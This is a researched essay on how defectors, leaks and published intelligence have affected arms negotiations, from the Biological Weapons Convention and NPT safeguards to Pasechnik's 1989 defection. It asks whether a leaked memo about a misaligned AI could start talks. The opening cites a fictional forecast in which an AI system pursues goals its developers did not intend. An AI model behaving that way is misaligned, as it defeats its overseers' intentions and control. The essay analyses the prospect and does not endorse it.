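# Defectors, leaks and weapons negotiations, and whether a leaked AI document could start talks

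## What counts as a revelation, and how to tell whether it changed a negotiation

In arms diplomacy, a revelation occurs when someone passes secret information about a weapons programme to a government or public from which the programme's owners wanted to hide it. Insiders have revealed Soviet work on biological weapons and Israeli work on nuclear ones, and an exile group has revealed nuclear sites in Iran. Historians and diplomats still disagree about how those revelations affected negotiations, and the question now interests people who worry about advanced AI. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from a group called the AI Futures Project, Chinese approaches about an arms control treaty lead nowhere. Two months later, a whistleblower leaks a laboratory memo about a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend), and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause,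 with China joining in. There is no long record of AI leaks, so past weapons revelations are the closest evidence on whether a real leak could have that effect.

Much of that record turns on two treaties, one on biological weapons and one on nuclear weapons. Only the nuclear treaty has inspectors.

### Why one treaty has inspectors and the other has none

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty text, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective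 or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids weapons to deliver them, and it gave members nine months to destroy old stocks.

So the ban depends on what an agent is for. The same flask of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a bomb plant, and often only the people who work there know its purpose. Under the treaty, a member that suspects another of cheating can only consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one now.

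Britain had proposed somewhat more in 1969, but accounts differ on how much. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, says Washington and Moscow deleted the British draft's research ban and verification provisions when they settled the final text. He says this in lecture slides from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. The British minister Joseph Godber gave Parliament a narrower description (Hansard, *HC Deb 19 November 1971 vol 826 cc232-3W*, 1971). He said the lost provisions were an express ban on use and a procedure for complaints about use that involved the UN Secretary-General. If Godber was right, the deleted "verification" was a way to investigate an alleged attack, not a plan for routine visits to factories.

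In *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Fred Iklé conceded to the Senate in December 1974 that verifying the BWC would be difficult in closed societies, but he recommended the treaty anyway. He argued that the weapons were of doubtful military use, so the United States would give up nothing it wanted and verification mattered less. He added that the weapons were morally repugnant and that wide membership might discourage a pointless race. The United States had already destroyed its own stockpile. Iklé also warned senators not to treat the BWC as a precedent for other agreements. In hindsight, his argument about military use was weak, because the fact that American generals had no use for the weapons was poor evidence about Soviet generals, who were then at the start of a large new programme.

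There is also a technical obstacle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, points out that militarily useful amounts of a biological agent can be small, whereas chemical weapons take tons, and that dangerous pathogens have legitimate uses in medicine and defence.

Governments did try to close the gap. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) traces the attempt from 1991, when the members set up an expert group that assessed 21 possible verification measures. A negotiating group then met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001, but its last working draft still had more than a thousand pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. When the chairman offered a compromise text in 2001, the United States rejected it as ineffective. The US government also worried about exposing its biodefence work,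 and the country's drug and biotechnology companies feared for their trade secrets. The talks collapsed. Nicholas Sims, writing for the Acronym Institute just before the collapse, thought most members had hoped to get biological disarmament "on the cheap". Members are still negotiating. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a working group whose remit includes compliance and verification had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

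The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, by contrast, splits its members into two classes. *Legally Bound*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), counts 191 parties, of which five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are nuclear-weapon states. The other 186 have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, the declarations and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs.

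The NPT provides for inspections partly because the inspectors already existed. George Bunn (2006), one of the American negotiators, recounts the history in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*. From the 1950s the United States exported research reactors, some with bomb-usable uranium, on condition that inspectors could visit, and the IAEA grew out of that trade. By the time treaty talks began in the 1960s, both superpowers had helped design the agency's inspection system. Even so, safeguards were the hardest part of the negotiation. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet nationals, in plants that Western Europe's own nuclear agency, Euratom, already inspected. At one point the Americans submitted a draft with no inspection article. The final wording let countries make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other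 States", which allowed Euratom to take part without being named.

The superpowers probably found it easier to agree on inspections in the NPT because the rules would apply to other countries. The treaty obliges none of the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, and the Soviet Union refused them even for its civilian reactors. The BWC bound the United States and the Soviet Union on the same terms as everyone else, so a real inspection system would have sent foreigners into American and Soviet laboratories.

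Routine nuclear safeguards inspections, as the IAEA describes them, cover only certain points in facilities and other places that hold known nuclear material, so they will not find undeclared buildings. The agency can ask for a special inspection when a state's information seems inadequate, but it needs some reason to ask. A tip can tell it where to ask to go. The biological weapons treaty, by contrast, has no inspectorate, so a government that learns of a violation has to decide for itself what to do about it.

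### Four channels and four outcomes

Secrets about weapons come out in four main ways, and they differ in who learns first and who controls the publicity.

A defector, an insider who leaves for another state, can secretly tell that state's government what he knows. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet biological weapons institute, did this in 1989. His hosts could then choose whether to publish, protest quietly or wait. A whistleblower, an insider who thinks his own organisation is doing wrong or running a grave risk, can go to the press, as the Israeli nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu did in 1986. Governments and the public then learn at the same time, so no government can choose the timing. An exile group or another third party can call a press conference, as Iranian exiles did over the Natanz site in 2002. Exile groups usually want the regime gone, which gives listeners a reason to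 doubt them even when they are right.

Finally, a government can publish its own intelligence to put pressure on another state, a practice known as coercive disclosure. In October 1962 the American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Publication by a government carries official weight, but the government chooses what to show and may be lying. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of germ warfare in Korea. According to the CISSM slides, Soviet Central Committee documents from 1953 explicitly described the charges as fraudulent.

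The channels mix in practice. A government can hand its intelligence to a friendly reporter or exile group and let them take the credit. Some leaks have no known source, and others are accidents.

The claim that a revelation "brought them to the table" can mean any of four things. One government may put private pressure on another, often through a démarche, a formal protest or request delivered out of public view. The two may open talks. They may sign an agreement. The state with the secret programme may stop it, which is compliance. One of these outcomes doesn't always lead to the next, and the history of the BWC has examples of the process stopping at nearly every stage.

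After anthrax from a military site killed people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Carter and Reagan administrations privately pressed Moscow about it in six or seven démarches, by the count in the CISSM slides. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the convention or destroying détente, and no inspection followed. The verification negotiations of 1995 to 2001 were long and serious but produced no agreement. The BWC is an agreement, but the Soviet Union, a major signatory, broke it from the start. When it ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it possessed no biological weapons, yet it went on developing them for well over a decade, the largest violation in the treaty's history. For anyone hoping that a leak will slow a dangerous technology, the most worrying gap is the one between signing an agreement and complying with it.

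### Four questions to put to any case

Suppose a secret comes out and talks follow. The timing alone proves little. Four questions help to separate the strong cases from the merely well-timed ones:

1. Was the information new to the government that acted on it?
2. Is there documentary evidence that it changed a decision?
3. What else changed at the same time?
4. Which of the four outcomes followed, and for how long?

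It is often hard to tell whether a revelation was new, and to whom. The Iranian exiles held their press conference on 14 August 2002. According to Gerami and Goldschmidt's *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (2012), Washington had reportedly briefed the IAEA on Iran's secret work nearly three months earlier, and several member states had been giving the agency indications of undeclared activity since the early 1990s. If that is right, the exiles changed what the public knew far more than what officials knew. That may still have mattered a great deal, because officials can ignore a private briefing more easily than front-page news. But publicity is a different mechanism from telling a government something it didn't know, so a case that worked through publicity is poor evidence for the power of new information.

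Documents are the best test of whether anyone changed his mind, ideally the internal papers of the government that made the decision. From about 1965 to 1971, American agencies fed Moscow false information about biological weapons, partly through a Soviet military intelligence officer they had recruited. After President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, they added the false claim that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive programme. The CISSM slides report no mention of the deception in any available Politburo document, and no informant who had heard of it. The archives are far from complete, and the deception could plausibly have helped push the Soviet Union to expand its own programme, but it is not an established cause.

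Documents can mislead too. Bunn and a colleague worked out the core of the NPT's safeguards article in informal meetings with two Soviet diplomats, when neither side's instructions allowed any movement. Bunn wrote the first rough draft, but the four agreed that the Americans would cable the result to Washington as a "Soviet delegation draft" while the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. The head of the US delegation separately told the Secretary of State the truth. A historian who found only the cable would credit Moscow with a concession that an American had drafted.

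Other events may also explain a change in a negotiation. The BWC's members began their search for verification measures in September 1991, less than two years after Pasechnik defected and while British and American officials were pressing Moscow over what he had told them. Despite the timing, Revill and colleagues attribute the search to the end of the Cold War, the discovery during the Gulf War of how much Iraq's biological programme mattered, and progress on a chemical weapons treaty that included inspections. Pasechnik's defection may have made a few officials more determined, but the other causes look sufficient without it.

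The question about duration matters because a case can look like a success when an agreement is signed and a failure five years later. Delays also matter. The IAEA's board took more than two years after the exiles' press conference to find Iran formally in breach of its safeguards agreement. The wider dispute has outlasted any single round of diplomacy. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Mark Goodman, 2026) describes how the conference that reviews the NPT ended in deadlock over Iran in May 2026.

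### Why the famous cases mislead

Even a careful verdict on each famous case would leave the problem of selection bias. Books and documentaries get made about revelations that were followed by summits, not about those that a desk officer read, filed and forgot. Anyone who reasons from the cases they have heard of is therefore using a sample already filtered for success.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose there have been 100 revelations, of which 10 led to talks and 90 did not. Historians write up 9 of the 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures. A reader of the whole literature finds 18 cases, half of which led to talks, and concludes that a revelation has a 50% chance of starting a negotiation, when the true figure is 10%.

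The British and American protest of May 1990, based on Pasechnik's evidence, is well known because site visits followed in 1991. Counting the six or seven earlier protests over Sverdlovsk, private pressure about Soviet biological weapons succeeded, at best, once in seven or eight tries. That tally is crude, because the earlier protests concerned an accident and had no senior insider behind them, and repeated complaints about the same event are hardly independent trials. If anything, the contrast might show that a good source makes the difference, a possibility that can't be examined by looking at the 1990 protest alone.

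Some of the bias may run the other way. When a government confronts a rival in private and the rival quietly gives way, both have reasons never to disclose it, so the success does not enter the record. It is hard to say how many such cases exist, but publicity-driven cases are probably over-represented among the known successes.

Some breakthroughs in weapons talks seem to have needed no defector or leak. The BWC became possible in March 1971 when the Soviet Union dropped its demand to ban chemical weapons in the same treaty. Negotiators agreed on inspections for the NPT through years of haggling and, according to Bunn, some walks in the mountains near Geneva. A fair test of the effect of revelations has to include such cases, along with little-known informants and disclosures that governments ignored or that turned out to be false.

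## What theory and statistics say about disclosure and bargaining

A disclosure can open talks only if secrecy helped keep the two sides apart. Political scientists who study why wars happen have a fairly well-developed account of when secrecy does this.

### Why governments don't simply tell each other

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that wars are costly, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement a war produces. In his example, two players divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so a fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that gives both players more than $30 is better than fighting. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the fractions c_A and c_B of the prize. Then both prefer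 peace if A's share falls between p − c_A and p + c_B, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. It exists as long as fighting costs something, the prize can be divided and the leaders don't enjoy gambling.

The two sides may still fail to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. If each player is sure of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Between fully rational leaders, this disagreement has to come from private information, which is what one side knows about its strength, intentions or risks that the other does not. Sharing that information would reveal the deal they are missing, so it is puzzling that they don't share it.

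Fearon's answer is that each side also wants a good bargain, which gives it a reason to misrepresent. If A would demand less after B announced that it was ready to fight, B would make the announcement whether or not it was true. A knows this, so A learns nothing from the announcement. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning changed little in Berlin.

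A government can make its claims credible by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, but those steps often make war more likely. Sometimes a government also can't prove its strength without giving up a military advantage. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about a 50% chance if it attacked at once. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan. A similar problem arises with weapons programmes, because the evidence that would convince a rival is often the design or test result that the programme's owners most want to hide.

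A leak can get past this barrier. It does nothing about the other main obstacle in Fearon's account, the commitment problem, where the two sides agree on all the facts and still can't trust a deal to last. A state that expects to be much stronger next year cannot bind itself not to use the strength, so its rival may prefer a war now to the peace it will have to accept later. In Fearon's model, A's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂ after one period, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the states value the next period relative to the present one. B attacks at once if

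δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

In other words, B attacks if it expects to fall far behind and war would not harm it too much. A leak can create this problem by revealing that one side is about to pull far ahead, which gives the other side a reason to attack immediately. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

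Theory of this kind also predicts individual cases poorly. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Talks are probably similar, in that the same leak might start a negotiation one year but not another. This is a further reason not to read too much into a single famous case.

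### Why people believe leaks, and why that makes them worth faking

Fearon's reasoning about governments also applies to leakers. A government's claim about its own programme is suspect because the government chose to make it. A leak is more believable because the owner of the secret tried to prevent it, and because the leaker often risks prison or exile, which few people would risk for a lie. Leaked papers also tend to contain routine details, such as names and budget lines, that outsiders can check.

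If rivals discount official statements and trust leaks, anyone who wants to deceive them has a reason to arrange a leak. American agencies used a recruited Soviet officer for part of their biological weapons deception, presumably because his superiors would trust him more than a press release.

The recipient can at least ask who gains if it believes the document. If a leaked memo showed that an AI company's own researchers feared losing control of a system, a rival government might read it as honest alarm, or as a trick to make that government slow down while the company carries on. A trick is less likely if the memo does its owner real damage at home, such as lawsuits or a hostile inquiry, and less likely still if the rival's own scientists can reproduce the problem. Neither check is conclusive. A true leak may also suit the government it came from, and a determined forger may accept some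 damage.

### The cost of showing proof

A government that wants to expose someone else's cheating has a different problem, because it may be unable to say how it knows. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), call this a disclosure dilemma. Exposure can bring sanctions on the violator or deter others, but it also has "adaptation costs", because the violator learns how it got caught. After Germany released drone photographs from the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders were able to destroy the mass graves that the pictures showed. Leaving out the sensitive details doesn't help much, because governments have reasons to lie about their rivals, so an accusation without the evidence convinces few people.

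*Coercive Disclosure* (2023), by Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman, examines how governments publish intelligence to put pressure on a target. Publication can deprive the target of surprise and deniability, and can rally other states against it. But the publisher is an interested party, so by Fearon's logic it has to show evidence, and the evidence can help the target hide its activities better in future. The 1962 photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba put pressure on Moscow and rallied support for President Kennedy. In March 1963, however, American analysts complained in a CIA memorandum, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Even good evidence may not stop the target. The United States and Britain published intelligence about Russia's plans before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which helped to unite their allies but did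 not prevent the invasion.

Some secrecy results from bureaucratic caution. Byman (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an American system that often bars foreigners from seeing reports even when they reveal no especially sensitive source, and that threatens individual officers with harsh penalties. When a government keeps a secret, it may have weighed the consequences, or an official may have just chosen the safest classification.

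As a remedy, Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that works as a "bank vault". A state hands over its evidence in confidence, the body's experts check it against other information, and the body publishes only its conclusion. This protects the state's sources and makes the accusation more credible, because a more neutral judge has assessed it. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure for handling confidential material.

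They tested the idea on the IAEA in an article, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), and in *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), a chapter of their book. They collected new data on the intelligence that governments gave the agency and analysed it alongside the full set of known proliferation cases. As the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing follows closely from the theory and is easy to believe, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to better protection. The agency's use of national intelligence grew after 1991, when the Cold War was ending and the agency's inspection powers were expanding, and either change might have discouraged secret plants.

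Acton (2014) takes a compatible view in *International Verification and Intelligence*, arguing that sharing intelligence is risky for both the agencies that give it and the inspectors who receive it, but that verification can't do without it. The vault also has a political drawback, because a government influences whom the inspectors look at when it chooses which secrets to deposit.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so it also lacks a body that can receive secret intelligence and keep it confidential. This probably makes private pressure more common in biological cases than in nuclear ones, whatever its chances of success.

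### When publicity makes cheating look common

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) argues that exposing violations can weaken a treaty, contrary to the common assumption that it strengthens one. A state that learns how many others are cheating may conclude that breaking the rules carries little shame, an effect Carnegie and Carson call pessimism. They borrow the idea from research on subjects such as tax evasion, where people who can't see others cheating underestimate how common it is and so keep paying. A state may also learn that a particular neighbour is building a weapon and want one for protection, which they call the threat mechanism.

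Their model has three players. A violator may cheat. An enforcer sees whether it does and decides whether to publish the evidence. An onlooker knows only what the enforcer publishes, and decides whether to cheat as well. If the violator would back down under pressure, publication helps, because the onlooker sees the rule working. If the onlooker would obey the rule regardless, publication does little harm. The enforcer should hide the evidence only when the violator would keep cheating anyway and the onlooker would cheat too if it were certain of the violation.

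To test this, Carnegie and Carson studied 13 secret nuclear programmes that were active after about 1967, when the norm against new nuclear states was taking shape. They used declassified American documents to judge whether US officials expected each programme to stop and other states to react by seeking weapons. Then they checked what the US government did with its intelligence.

| | Officials expected the programme to stop | Officials did not expect it to stop |
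|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Shared: Algeria, Libya | Shared: Argentina, Brazil |
| High risk that others would follow | Shared: Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | Hidden: India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

All 13 cases fit the prediction, though the authors concede that other motives could explain the Pakistani case equally well. The documents also give some direct support. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote of Israel's programme that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

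Rival explanations fit the evidence less well. A wish to shield friends does not explain why Washington covered for Iraq and India, which were not allies. Fear of embarrassment over failure does not explain why it disclosed the programmes of Brazil and Argentina, where it expected to fail. A policy of hiding only the programmes of states outside the NPT does not explain why it covered for Iraq, which was a member.

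The theory fits all 13 cases, but the people who devised it also coded them, so the result deserves some caution. "Shared" is also a broad category that includes telling a few governments privately as well as authorised leaks to newspapers. American officials worried about South Korea's weapons programme quietly approached the countries that might sell it nuclear equipment, told reporters about their concerns and threatened to cut military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in 1976, but it is hard to say how much the newspaper stories added to the effect of the threats.

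A bigger limitation is that the study tests what American officials believed about publicity, not whether they were right. Nobody can observe what other governments would have done if Washington had announced Israel's bomb in 1969, so the claim that publicity weakens treaties still rests mostly on the model and on the officials' fears. The authors acknowledge that hiding violations is also risky, because states that suspect the enforcer of covering for cheats may overestimate how many there are.

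In six of the eight cases where Washington shared what it knew, it already expected the programme to stop. Because officials chose favourable cases, the share that ended in compliance overstates how well disclosure works in general. Whistleblowers don't select cases this way, so that figure may not apply to leaks. Carnegie and Carson remark that unauthorised leaks could reduce governments' freedom to hide violations, which means some leaks will reveal secrets that officials thought it safer to keep.

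### How inspection can endanger the inspected

Even if the revelation works and both governments want an agreement, they need a way to check that the other is complying. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that most arms control fails at this point. Inspectors need enough access to tell whether a state is cheating, but the same access can show an enemy what weapons the state has, where it keeps them and how to destroy them. If no level of access is both informative enough and safe enough, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer to stop. Fearon's Japanese generals faced a similar trade-off because they could not prove their strength without exposing their plan.

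The Carnegie Endowment (2012) published a complaint that many groups pressing the nuclear powers for more transparency would not consider whether transparency might weaken deterrence.

If a secret has already leaked, its owner loses less by letting inspectors in. But a leak that exposes a weakness may make the owner more determined to protect whatever is still secret. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the leak reveals that a programme exists or how it works.

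### Leaks from talks already under way

Trade negotiations have leaked often enough for researchers to study the leaks as a group. Matthew Castle and Krzysztof Pelc, in *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations* (2019), ask whether these leaks are offensive or defensive. An offensive leak pushes negotiators towards larger commitments, while a defensive one helps someone take back a concession. For example, an official who dislikes a clause passes the draft to a newspaper, the affected industry protests, and the minister drops the clause.

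Arms deals also have opponents at home, and a leak can end a deal. According to Carnegie and Carson, Brazil secretly agreed with the United States in 1975 to give up its order for German reprocessing plants, which can extract bomb material from used fuel, in return for arms and security guarantees. Brazil cancelled the deal after the American press learned of it.

In other respects trade is a loose comparison. Trade leaks usually reveal a draft or a bargaining position in a negotiation that already exists, so they can't show whether a leak starts talks. A trade ministry whose concession leaks can also return to the old tariff and try again next year, but a government can't forget that its rival has a secret weapon. The trade research is more useful for a later stage, when governments are already negotiating over a weapon or an AI system and someone who dislikes the draft could leak it.

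### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how a leak might change a rival government's mind, and how easily it might fail to. This is an illustration only, and none of the figures are estimates. Suppose the rival is racing to build a powerful AI system. Winning is worth 100 to it, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −200. Let c be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and w the probability that the rival wins if it doesn't. The expected value of racing is then

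(1 − c)(100w) − 200c.

An agreement to stop is worth 25.

| What the rival believes | w | c | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 0.4 | 0.05 | 28 | Race |
| After a leak about the danger | 0.4 | 0.10 | 16 | Agree |
| After a leak about the danger that also carries know-how | 0.7 | 0.10 | 43 | Race |

In the second row, the rival learns from the leak that catastrophe is twice as likely as it had thought, and talks become the better option. In the third, it also learns how to build the system, and it races harder than before. With c at 0.10, the know-how cancels out the warning if it raises w above 0.5. So a leaked description of a danger and leaked technical files could have opposite effects, even if they came from the same laboratory.

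The rival could prefer talks even if it thought the memo was probably fake. With w at 0.4, racing is worth 40 − 240c, which falls to 25, the value of talks, when c is 0.0625. Suppose the rival would put the risk c at 10% if it trusted the memo and at 5% if it didn't. If it trusts the memo with probability q, its overall estimate is 0.05 + 0.05q, which reaches 0.0625 when q is 0.25. The rival would therefore prefer talks if it saw more than a one-in-four chance that the memo was genuine.

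That result depends on the rival being nearly indifferent at the start, valuing racing at 28 and an agreement at 25. If it valued an agreement at only 20, it would need to trust the memo with a probability of about 0.67. A doubtful leak can therefore change a government's decision mainly when that government is already wavering.

Both governments also have to prefer the agreement. Suppose the country where the memo leaked is ahead, with a 0.6 chance of winning, and otherwise has the same payoffs. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 34 to it, so it turns down an agreement worth 25 even though its rival is asking for one. It accepts only once it puts the risk above about 13.5%. It could accept an uneven agreement at a slightly lower risk. At 12%, racing is worth about 29 to the leader and 11 to the rival, so both would prefer an agreement worth 30 to the leader and 20 to the rival.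 Agreements that both sides prefer to racing make up Fearon's bargaining range, and a leak that frightens only the weaker side may not be enough to create any.

The figure of 25 also assumes that everyone keeps the agreement. If a broken agreement would be worth nothing to the rival, then even after the leak, when the value of racing has fallen to 16, signing makes sense only if the rival thinks the agreement is at least 64% likely to hold.

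## Vladimir Pasechnik's secret debriefing and the private pressure on Gorbachev, 1989–1991

Britain and the United States used Vladimir Pasechnik's evidence about Soviet biological weapons almost entirely in private, so his case helps show what private pressure can do when the source is a senior insider. Unusually, some of the Soviet government's own papers have also become public, so historians can read what officials told each other while they denied the accusations to the West.

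### What Western governments suspected before 1989

The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979 killed 68 people, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik*, Wright's (2001) obituary in the Guardian. The affected district lay just downwind of a military biological facility, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly accused Moscow, but some American scientists were unconvinced. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, the biologist Matthew Meselson grew more doubtful after hearing from an American professor, fluent in Russian, who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April and had noticed nothing extraordinary. Other scientists pointed out that even if anthrax had leaked, it might have come from defensive research, which the BWC allows. This objection was reasonable, because the deaths couldn't show what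 the laboratory was for.

Intelligence officers were more certain. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a booklet from before the defection, accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. Christopher Davis, a doctor on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff who later questioned Pasechnik, says in a PBS Frontline interview, *Dr. Christopher Davis*, that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed the Soviet Union had a large, secret offensive programme. He says academics had cast doubt on the idea and the intelligence services had been heavily criticised. By his account, he and his colleagues knew "quite a lot of the bones" but not much of the flesh, and had little detail about actual weapons.

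### The organisation that hid the programme

Much of the missing detail concerned Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian effort to modernise Soviet biology. Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, says that General V. I. Ogarkov set up its research establishments in 1973, the year after the Soviet Union signed the BWC, and that in the 1980s Biopreparat had 25,000 employees and an annual budget of 100 million roubles. Some of its sites did legitimate medical work, which made the cover more convincing. According to Davis, the money came from the military budget.

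Biopreparat was one part of a larger system. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, his 2014 testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, the historian Milton Leitenberg lists three other parts, under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. He counts 40 to 50 facilities in all, plus a large military testing site.

The organisation also deceived its own staff. Leitenberg's slides for CISSM describe two cover stories, an "open legend" that an institute did civilian work and a "closed legend" that it did secret work on defence against germ weapons. Only people with a special clearance, 30 of the 4,200 staff at one institute, were officially told that the purpose was offensive. Others could presumably guess, and one senior scientist later remarked that only someone barely weaned could have failed to see what the work was for.

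The secrecy also limited what any defector could reveal. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the top leadership made its decisions. A defector like Pasechnik could describe laboratories, orders and colleagues, but not what Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew. Gorbachev's ignorance, real or pretended, became important later.

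### What Pasechnik revealed, and who doubted him

Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He told Urban that he was offered an institute in 1975, that its real work began only in 1980, and that nobody ever told him directly why it existed. He worked out its purpose from top-secret papers sent to him. According to Wright, he tried repeatedly to get some of the research switched to civilian uses. He defected in late October 1989, during a work trip abroad, saying he felt "disgust" and wanted to "help stop the programme".

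He also told Urban that he learned only after defecting that his work broke a treaty. This may be true, although it sounds too convenient. According to the CISSM slides, *Pravda* reported the BWC's entry into force without printing the articles that contain the ban, and other Biopreparat scientists also say nobody told them about the treaty.

British officials questioned Pasechnik for months. Davis remembers his heart sinking at the first message about the defector, because it described a strategic programme, meaning one intended to decide a whole war by attacking an enemy's homeland. Western analysts had been arguing over whether any Soviet germ weapons were meant for strategic or battlefield use. During the questioning, Pasechnik described an expensive, highly secret nationwide network that had operated continuously since the early 1970s. His questioners' papers went up through Whitehall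 to the prime minister.

Wright says that Pasechnik's information was at first "treated with caution" because the West knew little about him, but doesn't name any doubters. Davis and his colleagues probably weren't among them, since Pasechnik confirmed what they already believed. Their agreement was also a reason for care, because analysts who have been criticised for years over a theory have a motive to welcome a witness who supports it. Pasechnik was right, however. A second defector from Biopreparat backed him up in 1992, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme the same year.

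According to the CISSM slides, a remark Pasechnik made during his debriefing led American officials to rediscover that their own government had earlier deceived Moscow about germ weapons. The CIA then commissioned or wrote a study of what the Soviets had believed after 1969.

### Two governments keep quiet while a third prepares its story

The British told the Americans about Pasechnik very early, as they normally would, but neither government confronted Moscow for about half a year. When President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall fell, he did not mention biological weapons.

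The British government did not tell Parliament either. In Hansard (1990), the official record of debates, the Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave answers a question of 6 March about germ weapons in developing countries. He said that the government was concerned about several of them and did not comment on detailed information. On 27 April a member asked more broadly how Britain would detect any state that misused biotechnology for war. Waldegrave replied that evidence of a breach "would be a serious matter", according to Hansard. British intelligence had by then been collecting such evidence for six months. According to Davis, Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had also authorised a protest to Moscow by April.

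Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could tell the British and expected questions. Papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a staff member of the Communist Party's Central Committee, record their preparations. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents eight of these papers in translation.

A draft note of 19 December 1989 on the Sverdlovsk outbreak mentions persistent questions at home and abroad and a high-level decision to keep saying that the anthrax had natural causes, but it also hints that the military compound might have been involved. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a slightly more open draft proposal to 15 people. Moscow would tell the West that it was investigating the outbreak and would exchange some information about biological weapons with the Americans.

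The proposal lasted less than a week. On 10 January Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange would contradict every previous Soviet statement that the country had never had such weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and another Central Committee staffer complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" information on the subject, even to the few people who received the draft.

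Four months before any Western protest over Pasechnik's evidence, some Soviet diplomats were willing to make small concessions, but the military stopped them. Hoffman's account suggests that the defection made the subject urgent, and in January, at least, that urgency strengthened the cover-up.

### The démarche and a summer of denials

The American and British ambassadors in Moscow, Jack Matlock and Sir Rodric Braithwaite, delivered a joint démarche on 14 May 1990, or on 15 May according to the CISSM slides. Alexander Bessmertnykh, first deputy to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was among the officials who received it. According to Bessmertnykh's notes, the ambassadors said they had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Leitenberg summarises the rest of the message as an offer to avoid public discussion and "settle quietly".

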